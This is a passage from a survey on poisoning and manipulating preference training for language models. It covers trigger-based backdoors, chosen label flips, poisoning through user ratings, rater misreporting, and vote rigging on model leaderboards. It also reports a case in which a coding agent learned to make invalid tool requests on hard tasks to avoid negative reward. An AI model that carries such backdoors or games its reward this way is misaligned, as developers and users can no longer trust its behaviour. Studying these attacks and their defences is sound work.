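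In 2023, Rando and Tramèr used poisoned preference data to make a model comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger phrase was present. RankPoison, an attack from 2024, simulated a malicious rater who flips selected comparisons. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) state in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* that RankPoison made models write noticeably longer answers, and that a backdoor version did so only after a trigger word. Both attacks targeted RLHF with a separate reward model. Researchers have since compared many more models, mostly trained with DPO, and studied attackers with less access to the data. They have also followed poisoned models through later stages of training.

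### PoisonBench

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In one set of tests, they altered 3% (about 4,800) of the 160,800 training comparisons in HH-RLHF, a public dataset. They wanted the model to mention a particular company, politician or political issue when a trigger appeared, and they measured success by the increase in the share of answers that mentioned the target.

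The trigger made poisoned models mention the targets more often. Averaged over four targets, the increase ranged from 0.7 percentage points for Yi-1.5-9B to 82 for Qwen-1.5-14B. Without the trigger, most models mentioned the targets about as often as models trained on clean data, so ordinary testing would probably miss the backdoor. Larger models were not consistently safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the average increase was 8 points for the smallest model, 78 for the 14-billion-parameter model and 54 for the largest.

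A low score in this comparison is weak evidence that a model is robust. Fu and colleagues tried eight triggers on Llama-3-8B with the same target, and the increase ranged from 5 to 97 points. The trigger used in the main comparison gave an increase of 5.6 points. An attacker can try several triggers, so some of the models that seemed resistant may not be.

The other set of tests used UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores answers on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. Fu and colleagues relabelled about 3,100 of its 61,966 training comparisons, or 5%, to make the trained model's answers worse on one of these qualities when the trigger appeared. A separate reward model then scored the answers. Helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points, depending on the trained model, while honesty fell by at most 12.

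A backdoor can also respond to triggers absent from the training data. In one test, the trigger depended on the year stated in the prompt. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score was about 63 for years paired with clean data and 27 for years paired with poisoned data. For two later years not seen in training, the scores were 28 and 32. A developer who found the poisoned examples might therefore not know every condition that activates the backdoor.

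A model can also learn a poisoned preference without fully acting on it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the HH-RLHF comparisons in a DPO run so that models would express a negative view of AI when a trigger appeared. This raised the attack success rate (the share of triggered prompts that produced the unwanted behaviour) for both models tested, but the preference carried over only partly to the answers they wrote to new prompts.

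### Attacks through user ratings

The attackers in these studies can edit the training data. But *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) examines what an ordinary user could do by writing prompts and rating the model's answers up or down. The model writes every answer, so the attacker can reward a false statement only if the model has produced it.

In their main experiments, the researchers trained Zephyr-7B, an open model, with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization), which learns from ratings of individual responses instead of comparisons. Of the 2,000 training examples, 200 were poisoned and the rest came from UltraFeedback. The researchers then asked the model questions with one true and one false option.

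| Planted claim | False option chosen before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about an invented animal | 5% | 51% or 65%, depending on the attacker's prompts |
| False financial news | 34% | 81% |

Scores on a short general-knowledge test barely changed. The model also chose insecure code over a secure version in 53% of two-option questions.

On open-ended questions about the false facts, by contrast, the model went back to its original answers with datasets of up to 5,000 examples, even when 40% of them were poisoned. With 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. So the attack mostly made the model pick a false statement when shown one, a weaker effect than changing what it says unprompted. Insecure code was the exception, appearing in 60% of open-ended programming answers with only 200 poisoned examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest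 that strengthening something the model can already do is easier than replacing a fact.

Hillel and colleagues repeated the invented-animal test with DPO, again using 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. The reported effect was 11% on two-option questions and 5% on open-ended ones. KTO's figures on the two-option questions were 51% and 65%, though the researchers call the two methods' results comparable. The DPO result suggests that the method is not immune, but the effect in this test was small. The study did not test defences, and someone attacking a commercial system would also have to get past any checks the company applies to user feedback.

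### Poison at successive training stages

Before preference training, developers usually fine-tune a model on example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned this stage, the preference stage, or both, using Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The supervised data included 4,500 examples of refusing harmful requests, and the preference comparisons came from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. They inspected the answers by hand to see whether the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests.

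Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples, about 90, gave the backdoor a success rate above 90% immediately after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training on clean data then brought that rate close to zero, whether it used DPO or PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm in the RLHF pipeline. But a small amount of poison in the preference data brought the backdoor back.

| Refusal examples poisoned | Comparisons poisoned | Attack success rate |
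|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 0% | 2% | 100% |

Sanderson and colleagues treat the third and fourth rows as equal budgets of 1.5%. But the percentages refer to different datasets, and 0.5% of the refusal examples is only about 22 examples, so the two rows do not have the same number of altered items. The table still shows that a few poisoned examples in an earlier stage can reduce the amount of poisoned data needed later.

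RLHF with a reward model was harder to poison. Altering 5% of the comparisons had almost no effect by itself. Also poisoning 2% of the refusal examples produced a working backdoor in the larger models, but not in the smallest Qwen3 model. A round of DPO on clean data between the two poisoned stages largely prevented the backdoor. Testing each dataset separately could therefore miss an attack that needs both, although these results come only from models with at most 8 billion parameters.

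Clean preference training does not always suppress earlier poison so completely. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) poisoned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's reasoning examples and then ran DPO on 10,000 clean comparisons of correct and incorrect mathematical reasoning. The attack success rate fell but stayed above 50%, and the model's benchmark performance also fell. The type of clean data may explain the difference. Sanderson and colleagues' comparisons taught the model to avoid harmful answers, which directly opposed their backdoor, whereas the mathematical comparisons were not directly related to the attack.

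### Choosing which labels to flip

As in the bandit results, the damage from false labels depends heavily on which labels are false. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured this in reward models based on Llama-3.2, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, trained on about 102,000 safety comparisons.

To find the comparisons that mattered most, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, some of which people can interpret. They selected 32 safety-related features out of 16,384 and ranked every comparison by how strongly these features favoured the winner over the loser. The table compares the effects of flipping the top-ranked comparisons and flipping random ones on the reward model's score on a standard safety test.

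| Labels flipped | 1B, random | 1B, chosen | 3B, random | 3B, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 92.3 | 94.9 | 94.9 |
| 0.5% | 93.2 | 83.1 | 94.7 | 86.9 |
| 5% | 92.8 | 71.8 | 93.9 | 75.1 |

About 500 chosen flips did far more harm than 5,000 random ones. Scores for ordinary chat stayed roughly the same, so a general quality check would not have revealed the damage. Shi and colleagues did not train language models with these reward models, so the effect on a language model's answers is unknown.

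How few flips could an attacker manage with? Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, studied this question for the simplified form of DPO that they also used in their work on trimming, where each flip shifts the gradient by a fixed amount. The attacker wants training to end at a particular target policy. Write g for the gradient of the clean loss at that policy. The flips have to cancel g, and since features have length at most 1, each flip can contribute at most 2β. An exact attack therefore needs at least

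‖g‖ / (2β)

flips. If g has length 20 and β is 0.1, for example, the attacker needs at least 100. The true minimum may be much higher, or no suitable set of flips may exist, because the attacker can only relabel comparisons that are already in the dataset. Deciding whether a set exists is NP-hard in general.

Yang and colleagues give two methods for finding which preference labels to flip, with conditions under which each succeeds. They also give a way to certify, for some datasets, that no attack with a given number of flips can reach a given target. They tested these on synthetic data and on features from Stanford Human Preferences. Success depended on the geometry of the data, and one method worked much better when the possible shifts were less similar to one another. They did not fine-tune a language model, so the study helps explain what makes a dataset vulnerable but does not estimate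 how many flips would compromise a chatbot.

### Number or share of poisoned examples

In PoisonBench, Fu and colleagues varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the target's frequency rose roughly in a straight line with the share. They kept the size of the dataset fixed, so the number of poisoned examples rose with the share, and the test cannot separate the two effects. It therefore leaves open whether poisoning requires a fixed share of the data, which would make attacks harder as datasets grow. The fitted line also predicts exact rates poorly. For one target and Qwen-1.5-14B, it gives about 6% at a share of 3%, assuming natural logarithms, while the main experiment found about 65%.

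Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, varied the number of poisoned documents separately from their share of the training text. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and gave larger models proportionally more text. One hundred poisoned documents were too few to plant a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish, but about 250 were enough at every size. Those 250 made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

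Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They did not test preference training or whether the pre-training backdoors would survive it. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor.

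The closest evidence on preference feedback comes from Hillel and colleagues' test with false financial news. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false option 73% of the time, up from 34% originally. The test used KTO and gave the model only two options, so it provides little evidence about RLHF with a reward model.

A theoretical result appears to contradict these findings. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, consider an attacker who adds comparisons to an existing dataset and wants the trained model to follow a chosen policy closely on all prompts. For RLHF, one of their bounds on the number of added comparisons is

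(λ‖ω‖² + 2n‖ω‖) / 0.278,

where n is the number of existing comparisons, ω is the set of reward weights that makes the target policy best, and λ is a regularisation weight. This version of the formula applies when one answer doesn't affect the next prompt. If ‖ω‖ and λ are both 1, the bound is about 72,000 added comparisons for a dataset of 10,000 and about 718,000 for one of 100,000.

The formula is an upper bound. It proves that this many comparisons are enough, but a smarter attack might need fewer. Yang and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they describe it as showing that the attacker needs a number of comparisons proportional to the dataset. For DPO, Nika and colleagues also prove a lower bound, but it falls as the dataset grows. If λ is 1 and the target policy's parameters are at distance 10 from the starting model's, the bound is about 360 minus n, so it proves nothing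 about datasets with more than 360 comparisons.

Their comparison of DPO and RLHF has the same weakness. They conclude that DPO is less susceptible to poisoning than RLHF when the target policy is far from the starting model, whereas Sanderson and colleagues found DPO much easier to poison. The theoretical conclusion relies on the lower bound for DPO, so it is unsupported for large datasets.

Dataset size may plausibly still matter for the goal that Nika and colleagues study. Honest comparisons cover many of the prompts on which the attacker wants different behaviour, so each additional honest comparison pulls the model away from the attacker's target. In Yang and colleagues' bound, duplicating the whole dataset doubles the part of g that comes from the data and roughly doubles the minimum number of flips.

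Honest data is less effective against a backdoor. If the trigger almost never occurs in that data, adding more honest comparisons provides very little information about how to respond to it. This is an extreme case of the weak coverage described in the previous section. Hillel and colleagues similarly attribute their own result to the poisoned ratings all pushing in the same direction, while most ordinary feedback neither supports nor opposes them.

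So the number of poisoned examples probably matters more for narrow backdoors, while their share of the dataset probably matters more for changing behaviour that honest raters judge often. None of these studies varied the number and the share separately in RLHF with a reward model, so the distinction is a conjecture for that method.

### Robust losses and filters

A developer can change the loss function to reduce the influence of each false label. Fu and colleagues compared five losses on poisoned HH-RLHF data with Llama-2-7B. The table averages the effects on helpfulness and harmlessness. The last column compares each model with one trained the same way on clean data.

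| Loss | Drop when the trigger is present | Change when it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 30.0 | 6.5 |
| rDPO | 28.6 | 4.9 |
| SLiC-HF | 28.4 | 4.6 |
| SimPO | 27.6 | 4.3 |
| IPO | 22.7 | 11.6 |

rDPO corrects for labels that flip at random, and it hardly helped. That is unsurprising, since chosen flips have a pattern and random ones don't. IPO, which reduces overfitting, weakened the attack by about a quarter, but the poisoned data then had a larger effect on ordinary prompts. None of the losses came close to stopping the attack.

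Filtering tries to remove poisoned examples before training. It should be judged by how much of the poison it catches and how much clean data it removes. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) reports both for preference data, though for models that generate images. Detectors that looked for unusual reward scores caught at most 8.6% of the poisoned pairs when set to remove 5% of clean pairs, and at most 3% when set to remove 1%. The poisoned pairs had scores much like those of clean pairs.

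*TraceGuard* (2026) describes a much more effective filter for training data that combines images and text. Across 19 poisoned datasets, it caught 98.4% of the poison on average and removed 5.4% of the clean data. Three other filters caught between 7.4% and 46.9% on average. If we apply these rates to a dataset of 100,000 examples with 250 poisoned ones, the difference looks like this:

| Filter | Poisoned examples left | Clean examples removed |
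|---|---|---|
| Best reward-based detector | about 229 | about 5,000 |
| TraceGuard | about 4 | about 5,400 |

TraceGuard's rates may not hold for comparisons of text answers, because it looks for relationships in data that combine images and text. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language model as judge on poisoned text examples for supervised fine-tuning. Most configurations detected none of the poisoned examples, because the examples looked like normal material on the topic.

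Checking the labels may not help either. In *DPOison-VL* (2026), attackers redirected models that take both images and text by making invisible changes to the images in 2% of the preference data. Susceptibility did not rise or fall steadily with model size.

Shi and colleagues' feature ranking can also be used as a filter, by removing the comparisons in which safety features most strongly favour the rejected response. Removing 4% of the data this way raised the safety score from 92.3 to 94.2 for the smaller reward model and from 94.9 to 96.5 for the larger one. Removing 4% at random gave 93.0 and 94.3. They ran this test on ordinary data with no planted attack, so it does not measure how much poison the filter would miss or how much clean data it would wrongly remove.

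In principle, the method should work well against their own attack. Flipping a pair's label reverses the sign of its score, so the pairs that most strongly supported safety would move to the bottom of the ranking, where the filter removes data. But the developer would have to compute the features from a reward model trained on the poisoned labels, and that model might rank the pairs differently.

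### Rewards from automatic checks

Another option is to train without preference labels. A program can check the model's final answer to a mathematics problem against the known solution, or run tests on its code. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in the form that Sanderson and colleagues describe, has the model write several answers to each prompt, scores them with these kinds of checks, and makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. No rater compares the answers, so a dishonest rater cannot submit false preferences.

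This protection covers only the preference labels. An attacker could still poison the supervised examples that come first, or tamper with the solutions and tests that the checker uses. Sanderson and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which attackers poisoned GRPO training spread across computers that the developer did not control.

A checker can also miss the harm. In Hillel and colleagues' programming example, the secure and insecure versions both did what the user asked, so a test of whether the program works would give them the same reward. The developer would need a separate test for that security flaw.

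Developers still train on preferences for the many qualities of an answer that have no such test, including tone, helpfulness on open questions and whether a refusal was reasonable. Fu and colleagues note that developers rely on human annotators or other companies' language models to compare answers, usually without a full record of how the data was produced. According to Hillel and colleagues, companies also collect ratings from ordinary users and periodically update their models with them, which lets anyone with an account contribute to the training data.

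## Raters who misreport to steer the model

A strategic rater has an ordinary stake in how the model behaves and gives untrue answers only when they bring the model closer to what the rater wants. A careless rater makes mistakes with no aim, and someone who poisons preference data wants a particular result and will submit false labels under any rule that lets them through. A strategic rater's reports, by contrast, depend on how the developer combines them. For this reason, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats data collection as mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with rules under which people do best by telling the truth.

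### Five raters and one trait

Suppose five raters each state how formal a chatbot should be, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the developer trains it towards the mean. Their true preferences are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, so honest reports give a mean of 4. The rater who wants 6 can report 10 instead, which raises the mean to 4.8.

The others can respond in the same way. Once the five reports are 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10, nobody has a reason to change their report again. The mean is back at 4, but the developer sees a group split between two extremes, even though all five raters have fairly moderate views.

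If the developer uses the median, honest reports also give 4. Reporting 10 no longer helps the rater who wants 6, because the middle report is still 4. That rater can move the median only by reporting less than 4, which lowers it. The same reasoning applies to the other raters and to groups who coordinate. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) traces this result to the economist Hervé Moulin. The result requires a single scale and raters who always prefer outcomes closer to their own ideal.

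Raters can also exaggerate when they compare answers, though less obviously. When raters judge every pair equally often, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pooled labels ranks answers by average win rate, or Borda score. Suppose three raters rank the answers B, A, C from best to worst, two rank them A, B, C, and each rater judges all three pairs once.

| | Honest labels | Two raters misreport |
|---|---|---|
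| A against B | 2–3 | 2–3 |
| A against C | 5–0 | 5–0 |
| B against C | 5–0 | 3–2 |
| Total wins | A 7, B 8, C 0 | A 7, B 6, C 2 |

The two raters who prefer A put it in first place by claiming to prefer C to B. They label every comparison involving A honestly, and the data still show that most raters prefer B to A.

### Strategyproofness and its cost

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) defines an RLHF algorithm as strategyproof if labelling untruthfully never gets a rater a model they like better, whatever labels the others supply. An algorithm is ε-strategyproof if misreporting can raise a rater's expected reward by at most ε. In the paper's setting, each of k raters labels a fixed set of n comparisons, and a rater misreports by labelling as if they had different reward weights. The developer wants the highest average reward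 across raters.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes a strategyproof rule as a menu. The other raters' reports determine which results a rater can get, and an honest report always gets the one that rater likes most. In the formality example, the rater who wants 6 can set the median anywhere from 3 to 4, and an honest report gives 4. The same rater can set the mean as high as 4.8 or as low as 2.8, but an honest report gives only 4.

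Kleine Buening and colleagues show that two existing methods for raters with different preferences are not strategyproof, meaning that a rater can gain by misreporting. Suppose one rater cares only about detail and another only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 for detail and 0 for warmth. With honest labels, the total reward is 1 for A and 0.75 for B, so a method that maximises the total chooses A. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, A's apparent total falls to 0.5 while B's stays at 0.75. The method then chooses B, which raises the first rater's reward from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the second's from 0.5 to 0.

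A single rater can do much more harm than this. In a version of their worst case, ten of eleven raters care about accuracy, and an accurate answer gives each of them a reward of 0.1, or about 1 in total. The eleventh rater would get 0.01 from a different answer, which rhymes but is useless to everyone else. None of the raters cares about rhyme, but the eleventh claims to care about it as strongly as the method allows, which makes the rhyming answer look slightly better than the accurate one. The total true reward falls from about 1 to 0.01.

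Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters with stronger preferences label more consistently, so to exaggerate, the eleventh rater only has to choose rhyming answers about 73% of the time instead of half the time. In this example, one exaggerating rater can outweigh the ten honest ones only because their preferences are weak.

Strategyproof methods avoid this problem but can lose a lot of quality. Suppose ten raters each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others. They all share a second choice worth nearly 1 to each of them. The shared choice has an average reward of nearly 1, while any one rater's favourite averages about 0.1. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved that a deterministic strategyproof rule that can return three or more results must always follow one fixed rater. A randomised strategyproof rule can only mix rules that follow one rater with rules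 limited to two options. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that, in the worst case, a strategyproof RLHF method with k raters achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward, however much data it has.

### A median for reward models

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit by adding assumptions and accepting approximate strategyproofness. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), works as follows:

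1. Fit reward weights to each rater's comparisons separately.
2. Put a confidence set around each rater's weights.
3. For each feature of the answers, take the median weight across raters. Do this for every combination of weights in the confidence sets.
4. Choose the policy with the highest expected reward under the least favourable of these medians.

The guarantee requires that rewards be linear in known features and that a policy can set the average level of each feature independently. The best policy then pushes each feature as far up or down as possible, depending only on the sign of its median weight. This makes each feature a separate majority vote, so a rater gains nothing by claiming an extreme weight. Real features are often linked. For example, more detail usually makes an answer longer.

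If the algorithm knew the reported weights exactly, it would be exactly strategyproof. With limited data, estimation errors can change the sign of a median, so a rater may gain up to order κ√(d/n) by misreporting. Here d is the number of features, and κ is larger when the rater's comparisons cover the possible policies poorly. The average reward under honest reports falls short of the best possible by at most order

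√(d/k) + κ\*k√(d/n),

where κ\* measures coverage of the best policy only.

The term √(d/k) comes from using the median instead of the mean, and it shrinks as the number of raters, k, grows. The other term comes from estimation error and grows with k. Ignoring constants, logarithms and coverage, the two are equal when each rater labels n = k³ comparisons. With 100 raters, that is a million comparisons each, and with ten features each term would still be about 0.32. By comparison, InstructGPT's reward model used about 33,000 prompts in total. The formula is an upper bound, so less data may be enough.

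Wojtowicz and colleagues remove the gain from exaggeration by counting only which answer each rater prefers, not how strongly. One of their rules is random dictatorship, which picks a rater at random and does what that rater wants. Raters cannot gain by lying, because a rater's report matters only when the rule picks that rater. Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that ordinary pooled RLHF has the same average effect as this rule if raters always choose the answer they prefer, without Bradley-Terry randomness, and each rater supplies the same share of labels for every question. But random dictatorship is no better than other strategyproof rules in the example with ten favourites, where its average reward is about 0.1.

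### Weighting raters by past accuracy

When the same raters give feedback every week, a developer can reward accuracy with influence. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, have each rater report the probability that one answer is better than another, and use the weighted average of the reports in training. After deployment, the system learns which answer customers actually preferred. It then multiplies each rater's weight by

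1 − α × (average squared error of the rater's reports),

where α is of order √(ln N / T) for N raters and T rounds.

Under squared error, a rater keeps the most weight by reporting honestly. If a rater believes an answer has a 70% chance of being preferred, reporting 70% gives an expected error of 0.21, while claiming certainty gives 0.30. With five raters and 100 rounds, α is about 0.12, and a rater who is always 70% sure would finish with roughly three times as much weight by being honest as by always claiming certainty.

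Hao and Duan define regret as the squared error of the combined report minus that of the most accurate rater. Over T rounds, their rule has regret of order √T, while the mean has linear regret because inaccurate raters never lose influence. The median also has linear regret, even when everyone is truthful, because it can differ from the most accurate rater's report in every round.

The median doesn't encourage honesty here either, although it did in the formality example. These raters want influence for its own sake, so each tries to submit the report that the system will use. In the 2024 analysis, their reports converge on a common value that may be nobody's true opinion. Whether a rule is strategyproof therefore depends on what the raters want.

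The method also needs a true answer to check reports against. In the 2026 paper, raters judge things like whether a road is congested, and road sensors later provide the answer. Hao and Duan extend the method to a single rater per round, with regret still of order √T, but they note that ordinary crowdsourcing has no such sensors. Developers have no comparable record of whether a model's answer had the right tone.

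Kleine Buening and colleagues object that real raters care about what the final model does, not about their weight. A rater who cares about one topic could build up weight by reporting honestly on everything else, then misreport on that topic.

### Arms that inflate their own rewards

*The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation* (Feng, Parkes and Xu, 2019) studies a bandit problem with strategic arms. Each arm wants the learner to choose it as often as possible, like a restaurant that offers discounts to get better ratings. Arm i can change its own reward whenever the learner plays it, by up to Bᵢ in total, but cannot change other arms' rewards. The best arm leaves its rewards alone, since it has no reason to lower them.

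Under these rules, UCB, ε-greedy and Thompson sampling all have regret on true rewards of at most order

Σ max(Bᵢ, ln T / Δᵢ),

where the sum covers the inferior arms. All three stay safe as long as the total budget grows more slowly than T.

Per click changed, an attacker does much less damage to UCB by adding fake clicks than by erasing real ones. In the earlier example with click rates of 50% for headline A and 40% for B, erasing about 85 clicks on A made the site lose nearly 100,000. If B's publisher instead adds 1,000 fake clicks to B, B's average stays above 50% only until the site has shown B about 10,000 times. Those showings lose the site about 1,000 real clicks, roughly as many as the publisher faked. Inflating an arm's rewards makes the learner play it more, and the extra honest rewards dilute the fake ones. But the learner stops playing an arm whose rewards have been lowered,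 so few honest rewards arrive to correct the mistake.

Feng and colleagues also proved that an arm's best strategy against UCB is to use its whole budget as early as possible, whatever the other arms do. The arms' best strategies against ε-greedy and Thompson sampling are unknown. In simulations with three arms and 10,000 rounds, Thompson sampling had the lowest regret when every arm used its budget early.

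### Manipulating votes on model leaderboards

When people vote on options two at a time, they can always lower the best option's score by voting for its opponent. Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena, ranks language models by fitting Bradley-Terry scores to such votes. Users write a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Researchers have tested manipulation only in simulations based on past votes. In January 2025, the site's operators said they knew of no real attempts.

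To promote a model, an attacker must first recognise its answers. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) identified most models' answers with more than 95% accuracy, using a simple classifier based on word counts. Their simulated attacker votes only when the target model appears.

| Change in rank | False votes | Prompts submitted |
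|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 128th | 126 | 10,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

A given model appears in only about 1% of contests, so an attacker who votes only on the target wastes most of these prompts. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) also use the other 99%, because a vote on any pair shifts the other models' relative positions, as in the example with A, B and C. With 20,000 false votes added to about 1.7 million real ones, their method raised target models by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker voted only on the target. Target models still rose five or six places when they never appeared.

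Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, found that raters can raise a target model's rank with a very simple rule, voting for the target if it appears and otherwise for the weaker model. In a dataset of about 100,000 votes, fewer than 2,000 false votes raised a model two or three places, and 10,000 raised some models by 15. The number needed grows roughly in proportion to the dataset. The site's main text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, so a rise of two or three places there might take up to about 100,000 false votes.

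Some leaderboard manipulation requires no false votes. One model rose from 33rd to 18th place when Fleisig and colleagues added contests in Hungarian, a language in which it did relatively well. Another rose from 19th to 4th when they added ten copies of an unrelated model. The copies help if they usually lose to the promoted model but beat its rivals.

Huang and colleagues estimate that an attack on a system without defences costs about $440, almost all of it for building the classifier. Login requirements and limits on votes per account raise that cost by forcing the attacker to maintain many accounts. Other defences had mixed results.

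| Defence | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Accept each prompt only once | Adds an estimated $2.20 per prompt for retraining the classifier | Huang and colleagues |
| Suspend users who keep casting the same vote | Removes 80% of the gain for attackers who abstain when the target is absent, but random votes evade it | Min and colleagues |
| Flag unusual voting patterns | Attackers evade it by following the public ranking on other pairs | Huang and colleagues |
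| Publish slightly altered scores | Exposes attackers who follow the public ranking, but makes the ranking less accurate | Huang and colleagues |
| Discard votes that contradict past win rates | The best attacks still gain six or seven places | Min and colleagues |
| Give wins by low-ranked models less weight | Cuts the largest gain from added copies from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rises slightly | Fleisig and colleagues |

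The $2.20 estimate may be too high, because Min and colleagues' classifier also recognised models from their answers to prompts it had not seen in training. The last defence copies a voting rule used in Nauru. According to studies that Fleisig and colleagues cite, strategic voting seems much less effective there than in Kiribati, which uses the ordinary Borda count.

### Strategic raters and worst-case guarantees

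A worst-case guarantee like Exp3's is not enough to deal with strategic raters. It holds for every sequence of rewards, including one that such raters produce, but it limits regret only on the reported rewards and gives raters no reason to be truthful.

Suppose a learner chooses between two writing styles in each round, and the reward is the mean rating from five raters. Four raters value style A at 0.7 and style B at 0.6. The fifth values A at 0.4 and B at 0.6. The true means are 0.64 for A and 0.60 for B. If the fifth rater reports 0 for A and 1 for B, the reported means become 0.56 and 0.68. Exp3 then settles on B and has low regret on the reported ratings, but loses about 40,000 in true reward over a million rounds. The corruption budget C is 80,000, so even a bound of order C on true regret would not rule out this loss.

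If the reward were the median rating instead, it would be 0.7 for A and 0.6 for B whatever the fifth rater reported. The same algorithm would settle on A, and the fifth rater would gain nothing by lying. Regret bounds take the rule that turns ratings into rewards as given, so they cannot show which rule encourages honesty. The median does not always encourage honesty when raters score options separately, because a rater whose score for an option is the middle one can still change that option's median.

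Shi and colleagues' guarantee for imperfect raters has a similar limit, because it takes the total amount of misreporting as given.

But worst-case analysis is sometimes enough. Feng and colleagues' bound concerns true rewards and covers every manipulation within the arms' budgets. They proved that, for UCB, assuming each arm acts in its own interest would not lower the order of the bound.

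## Which assumptions of the guarantees hold in preference training

A developer might hope to protect RLHF by running it with a best-of-both-worlds algorithm. The argument for doing so has five premises:

1. The learner chooses its answers partly at random and can recheck options it has rejected.
2. Honest feedback is steady and random, so a departure from that pattern signals an attack.
3. Low total regret means that the model behaves safely.
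4. There are few options, and one of them is clearly best.
5. Corruption stays within the budget that the regret bound tolerates.

If all five premises hold, a model trained this way should stay safe even when someone poisons its feedback or raters misreport. An algorithm like Tsallis-INF, which never tests its feedback, needs all of them except the second.

### Random choice and rechecking

A learner trained on a fixed dataset cannot choose what feedback it gets. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied the training of OLMo 3, an open language model, in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. Its DPO stage uses about 260,000 comparisons that other language models produced beforehand. If one of those labels is false, the model has no way to get another label for the same comparison during training.

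Training against a reward model helps only a little, because a model fitted to older comparisons usually scores the new answers. Trying an answer again then repeats any mistake that model makes in scoring it. In *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), for example, the same reward model picks the answer pairs for DPO and scores new answers during reinforcement learning.

Some companies do train on live feedback. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Tab model on whether users accept the edits it suggests, and calls this approach unusual. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al.) describes a similar method for Composer, Cursor's coding agent. Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours, so most feedback concerns the version it is currently training. The first premise partly holds here, because the model samples its answers and later users can correct earlier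 users' mistakes.

Even so, Cursor's training of Composer at first violated bandit theory's assumption that the learner gets a reward for every choice. Cursor discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a garbled command to read a file. Because these attempts never earned a negative reward, Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting these attempts as failures.

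In a bandit problem, an adversary can alter rewards but cannot choose which arms are available to the learner. In preference training, users also write the prompts, so they can influence which responses the model chooses between. In the attack by Hillel and colleagues, the user asks the model to flip a coin and give either a true or a false statement, then upvotes the false one when it appears. Random choices like Exp3's don't prevent this, because the attacker can repeat the prompt until the model produces the false statement.

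Companies repeatedly update their preference data and reward models, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), so a new round of labelling can revisit old comparisons. But there may be too few rounds for the guarantees to be useful. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). With two options and five rounds, Tsallis-INF's worst-case bound is 13.6, which is uninformative because no learner can lose more than 5.

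If each version counts as a round and there is a new one every five hours, a year has about 1,750 rounds and the bound is about 238. With a gap of 0.1, always making the worse choice would lose only 175, which is less than the bound. Counting each user's response as a round makes T much larger, but then each version gives many answers before any of the feedback on them takes effect.

### Change without an attack

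Ordinary drift can trigger tests like SAO's, and preference data drift for many harmless reasons. Developers revise their labelling guidelines and hire new raters. The model's answers also change during training, so win rates can shift even if the raters' preferences stay the same.

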